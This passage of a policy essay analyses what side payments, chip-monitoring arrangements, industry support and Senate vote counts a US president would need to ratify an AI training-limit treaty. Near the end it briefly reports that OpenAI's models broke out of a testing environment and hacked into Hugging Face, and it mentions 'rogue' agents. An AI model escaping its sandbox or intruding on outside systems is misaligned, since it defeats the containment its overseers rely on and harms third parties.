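A hawkish senator would still matter most. Thune could do what Everett Dirksen did in 1963, asking for written assurances and then bringing colleagues with him. Hawley might instead ask for a liability law in return for his support. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told a hearing in September that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause, and that he rejected any antitrust exemption that would let them work together on safety. A liability law would cost the Treasury little but might turn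 some companies against the package.

### Why money for chips is a dangerous payment

Obama's funding for a uranium plant in Tennessee did not increase the number of deployed warheads, which New START capped. Critics disliked such spending, but it did not make the treaty's limits harder to verify.

Chips are different because they can be switched from a permitted use to a banned one from one day to the next. Suppose that, to win a senator's vote, a president promises a data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. At full speed it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow, in under three hours. Real training is less efficient and might take a day. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach a site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so they could arrive too late. The treaty would depend on continuously monitoring what the chips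 were doing, and every new data center would add to that work.

China's government would see the construction too. It could reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing to break out of the treaty, and it could respond by building more of its own.

The side payments in this table are all inferred. They run from those that would strengthen a limit on training to those that would undercut it.

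| Possible payment | Who might want it | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, intelligence staff and research on monitoring chips | Intelligence agencies, laboratories | Strengthens it |
| A larger government testing center | AI testers, Democrats | Strengthens it |
| Better cyber defenses for hospitals, banks and power grids | Most senators | None, and makes cheating less damaging |
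| Ships, missiles or nuclear modernization | Defense hawks | None on training, though China may object |
| Military software built on permitted models | Armed forces | Small if the models stay below the limit |
| A reserve of chips, kept switched off and under seal | Armed forces | Shortens the time needed to break out |
| Subsidies for chip factories and data centers | Companies, some states | Enlarges what inspectors must watch |
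| Military training runs above the limit | Defense hawks | Defeats it |

A president would do best to offer funding for cyber defense. Kreps and colleagues expect side payments to concern defense, and this one would also address hawks' fear that a rival will cheat, since a country that can withstand AI-driven attacks has less to lose if that happens. But both parties already want better defenses, so senators could expect to get the money without the treaty, the same problem that hurt Carter and Clinton.

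Data centers might not be popular. According to Landes, voters considered roughly 45 local measures on them in the 2026 midterms and passed about 33 that imposed restrictions, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Bob Corker and Lamar Alexander could welcome a uranium plant in Tennessee, but a senator today might prefer to keep a data center out of his state.

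Whatever the president offered, holdout senators would remember that funding for Obama's nuclear modernization plan soon fell below the promised amounts, so they would probably want the first year's money appropriated before they voted.

### The companies compared with the chemical industry

Some AI executives now make statements that would help a president sell a treaty. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model and called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic's step as halting development of its most advanced models,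 but Phillips's figures suggest something more modest. In September two AI company chiefs told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

Altman and Brockman also gave a commercial reason. They want shared standards so that more careful companies are not at a "competitive disadvantage." DuPont and Dow had a similar interest in 1997.

The chemical companies, however, had more to gain from a treaty and less to lose. The Convention banned weapons they did not sell, whereas a limit on training would restrict the AI companies' main product and might erase the American lead. The MIRI draft has its own version of the Convention's trade penalty, which is to deny chips to countries that do not join. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, so the penalty could hurt American companies if Taiwan's government and its main equipment suppliers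 joined and Washington did not. Without them, the penalty would have no force.

The AI industry is also less united than the chemical makers were. Phillips reports that others in the industry immediately criticized Amodei's proposal. The next day Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a model that anyone can download and train further. A company that gives away its models cannot report what users later do with them, so makers of such models would have strong reasons to oppose the treaty. They might resist it like Dixie Chemical, the small firm that feared for its trade secrets, but with far more money to spend on lobbying.

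The Chemical Manufacturers Association's endorsement gave senators evidence that the inspection rules would work, because its members had tested them. An AI executive's blog post or UN speech shows only that he favors limits in general. He may lose interest when he reads the clause on handing over training code, and his lobbyists may work against it. Senators would learn more if AI companies let outside inspectors try the proposed monitoring in a working data center and published the results.

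Hawley's complaint about companies "writing the regulations" shows how such help could backfire. In 1997, Donald Rumsfeld charged that regulation protects large companies. That charge would be more persuasive against a treaty that let existing models stay on the market but banned the training needed to compete with them.

### Counting votes in the next Senate

Democrats won nine Republican-held seats in November and will hold 56 seats in January 2027, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported a treaty, it would also need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them. The next table shows how many Republicans would vote yes in the new Senate if they did so at the same rate as in four earlier votes, rounded down.

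| Earlier vote | Republicans in favor then | Same share of 44 | Total with 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 14 | 70 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 |
| START I, 1992 | 88% | 38 | 94 |

A president whom senators saw as dovish would start from the first two rows. New START's share would be enough with three votes to spare, but a verified limit on training would probably do worse, because it is more intrusive than New START and the Republicans most open to arms control have mostly left the Senate. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be the only one left of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, because Democrats won Susan Collins's seat in Maine. Some Democrats might also defect, especially those from states where AI companies employ many people, and the president would need another Republican to replace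 each one. A dovish president could therefore easily need 15 Republicans and start with fewer than five.

That case is hypothetical for now. The Senate elected in November sits until January 2029, when Trump's term ends, so a Democratic president could not submit a treaty until after another election for a third of the seats.

Trump would find the votes much more easily. If he signed a verified limit and won only half of his party, he would need 45 of the 56 Democrats, and 17 senators have already asked him for an agreement. He would have to offer Republicans little. Democrats, however, would control the Foreign Relations Committee and could adopt conditions by simple majority. As in 1988, they would probably use that power to guard against a later change of mind, by requiring regular reports and consultation before withdrawal. They might also try to make ratification conditional on a domestic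 testing law, which he has resisted.

Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead in AI, so by the logic of the ratification premium, his signature on a limit would be strong evidence that he thought China would comply. But he is also bargaining with Xi over tariffs and farm purchases. A hawkish senator might suspect that Trump had traded away that lead for soybean sales, and ask for the kind of assurances he would demand from a dovish president.

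This easier route to consent is also unlikely. A president who calls the danger a hoax has little reason to sign a treaty against it, and the senators who would trust a treaty he signed have the least reason to press him for one. He is more likely to submit a notification agreement, or to conclude one without the Senate.

CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in* (2026) reports that the class of 19 is the largest in almost five decades. Most will have no voting record on treaties, which makes any count of likely votes uncertain. But new members could join an observer group before they take a public position, and the president could learn their demands early.

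### What would raise or lower the price

A tested way to monitor chips would probably do more than any other development to reduce the concessions and side payments needed to win Senate consent. It would answer the main security objection and give the intelligence agencies something they could endorse. Early Chinese cooperation would also help, for example if China opened a data center to a trial inspection before the treaty was signed.

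New evidence of Chinese bad faith would lead senators to demand more in exchange for their consent. Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and he argued that the American lead was the best defense. If that view prevailed, hawks would treat any limit as a sacrifice of security, even one that inspectors could verify well. If the American lead narrowed, hawks might want to race harder, or they might decide that an equal limit had become a good deal. Countries usually find equal limits less attractive when they are ahead. Henry Jackson demanded equal numbers in 1972 because the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers.

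A serious AI incident might not help a treaty. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of approval. Senators would also ask whether the treaty would have prevented the incident, as they did about the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Tokyo sarin attack.

The incidents so far are weak evidence for a training limit, because a ban on larger training runs would not have stopped models that already existed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In December Sanders pointed to recent disruptions of air travel, banking and email, and to "rogue" AI agents. These cases better support a notification agreement or domestic rules on testing.

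An accident during the training of a new model would make a stronger case for a treaty, particularly if it harmed both countries. An attack by a Chinese model on American hospitals would probably split the Senate. Democrats would argue that it showed the need for a treaty, and Republicans that China would break one. If nobody could trace the attack, senators of both parties would ask how inspectors could do better.

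An incident could also rush the Senate, and haste hurt the test ban treaty in 1999. After a disaster, the president's opponents would have a popular reason to demand a quick vote on a treaty that neither the laboratories nor the intelligence agencies had finished studying.
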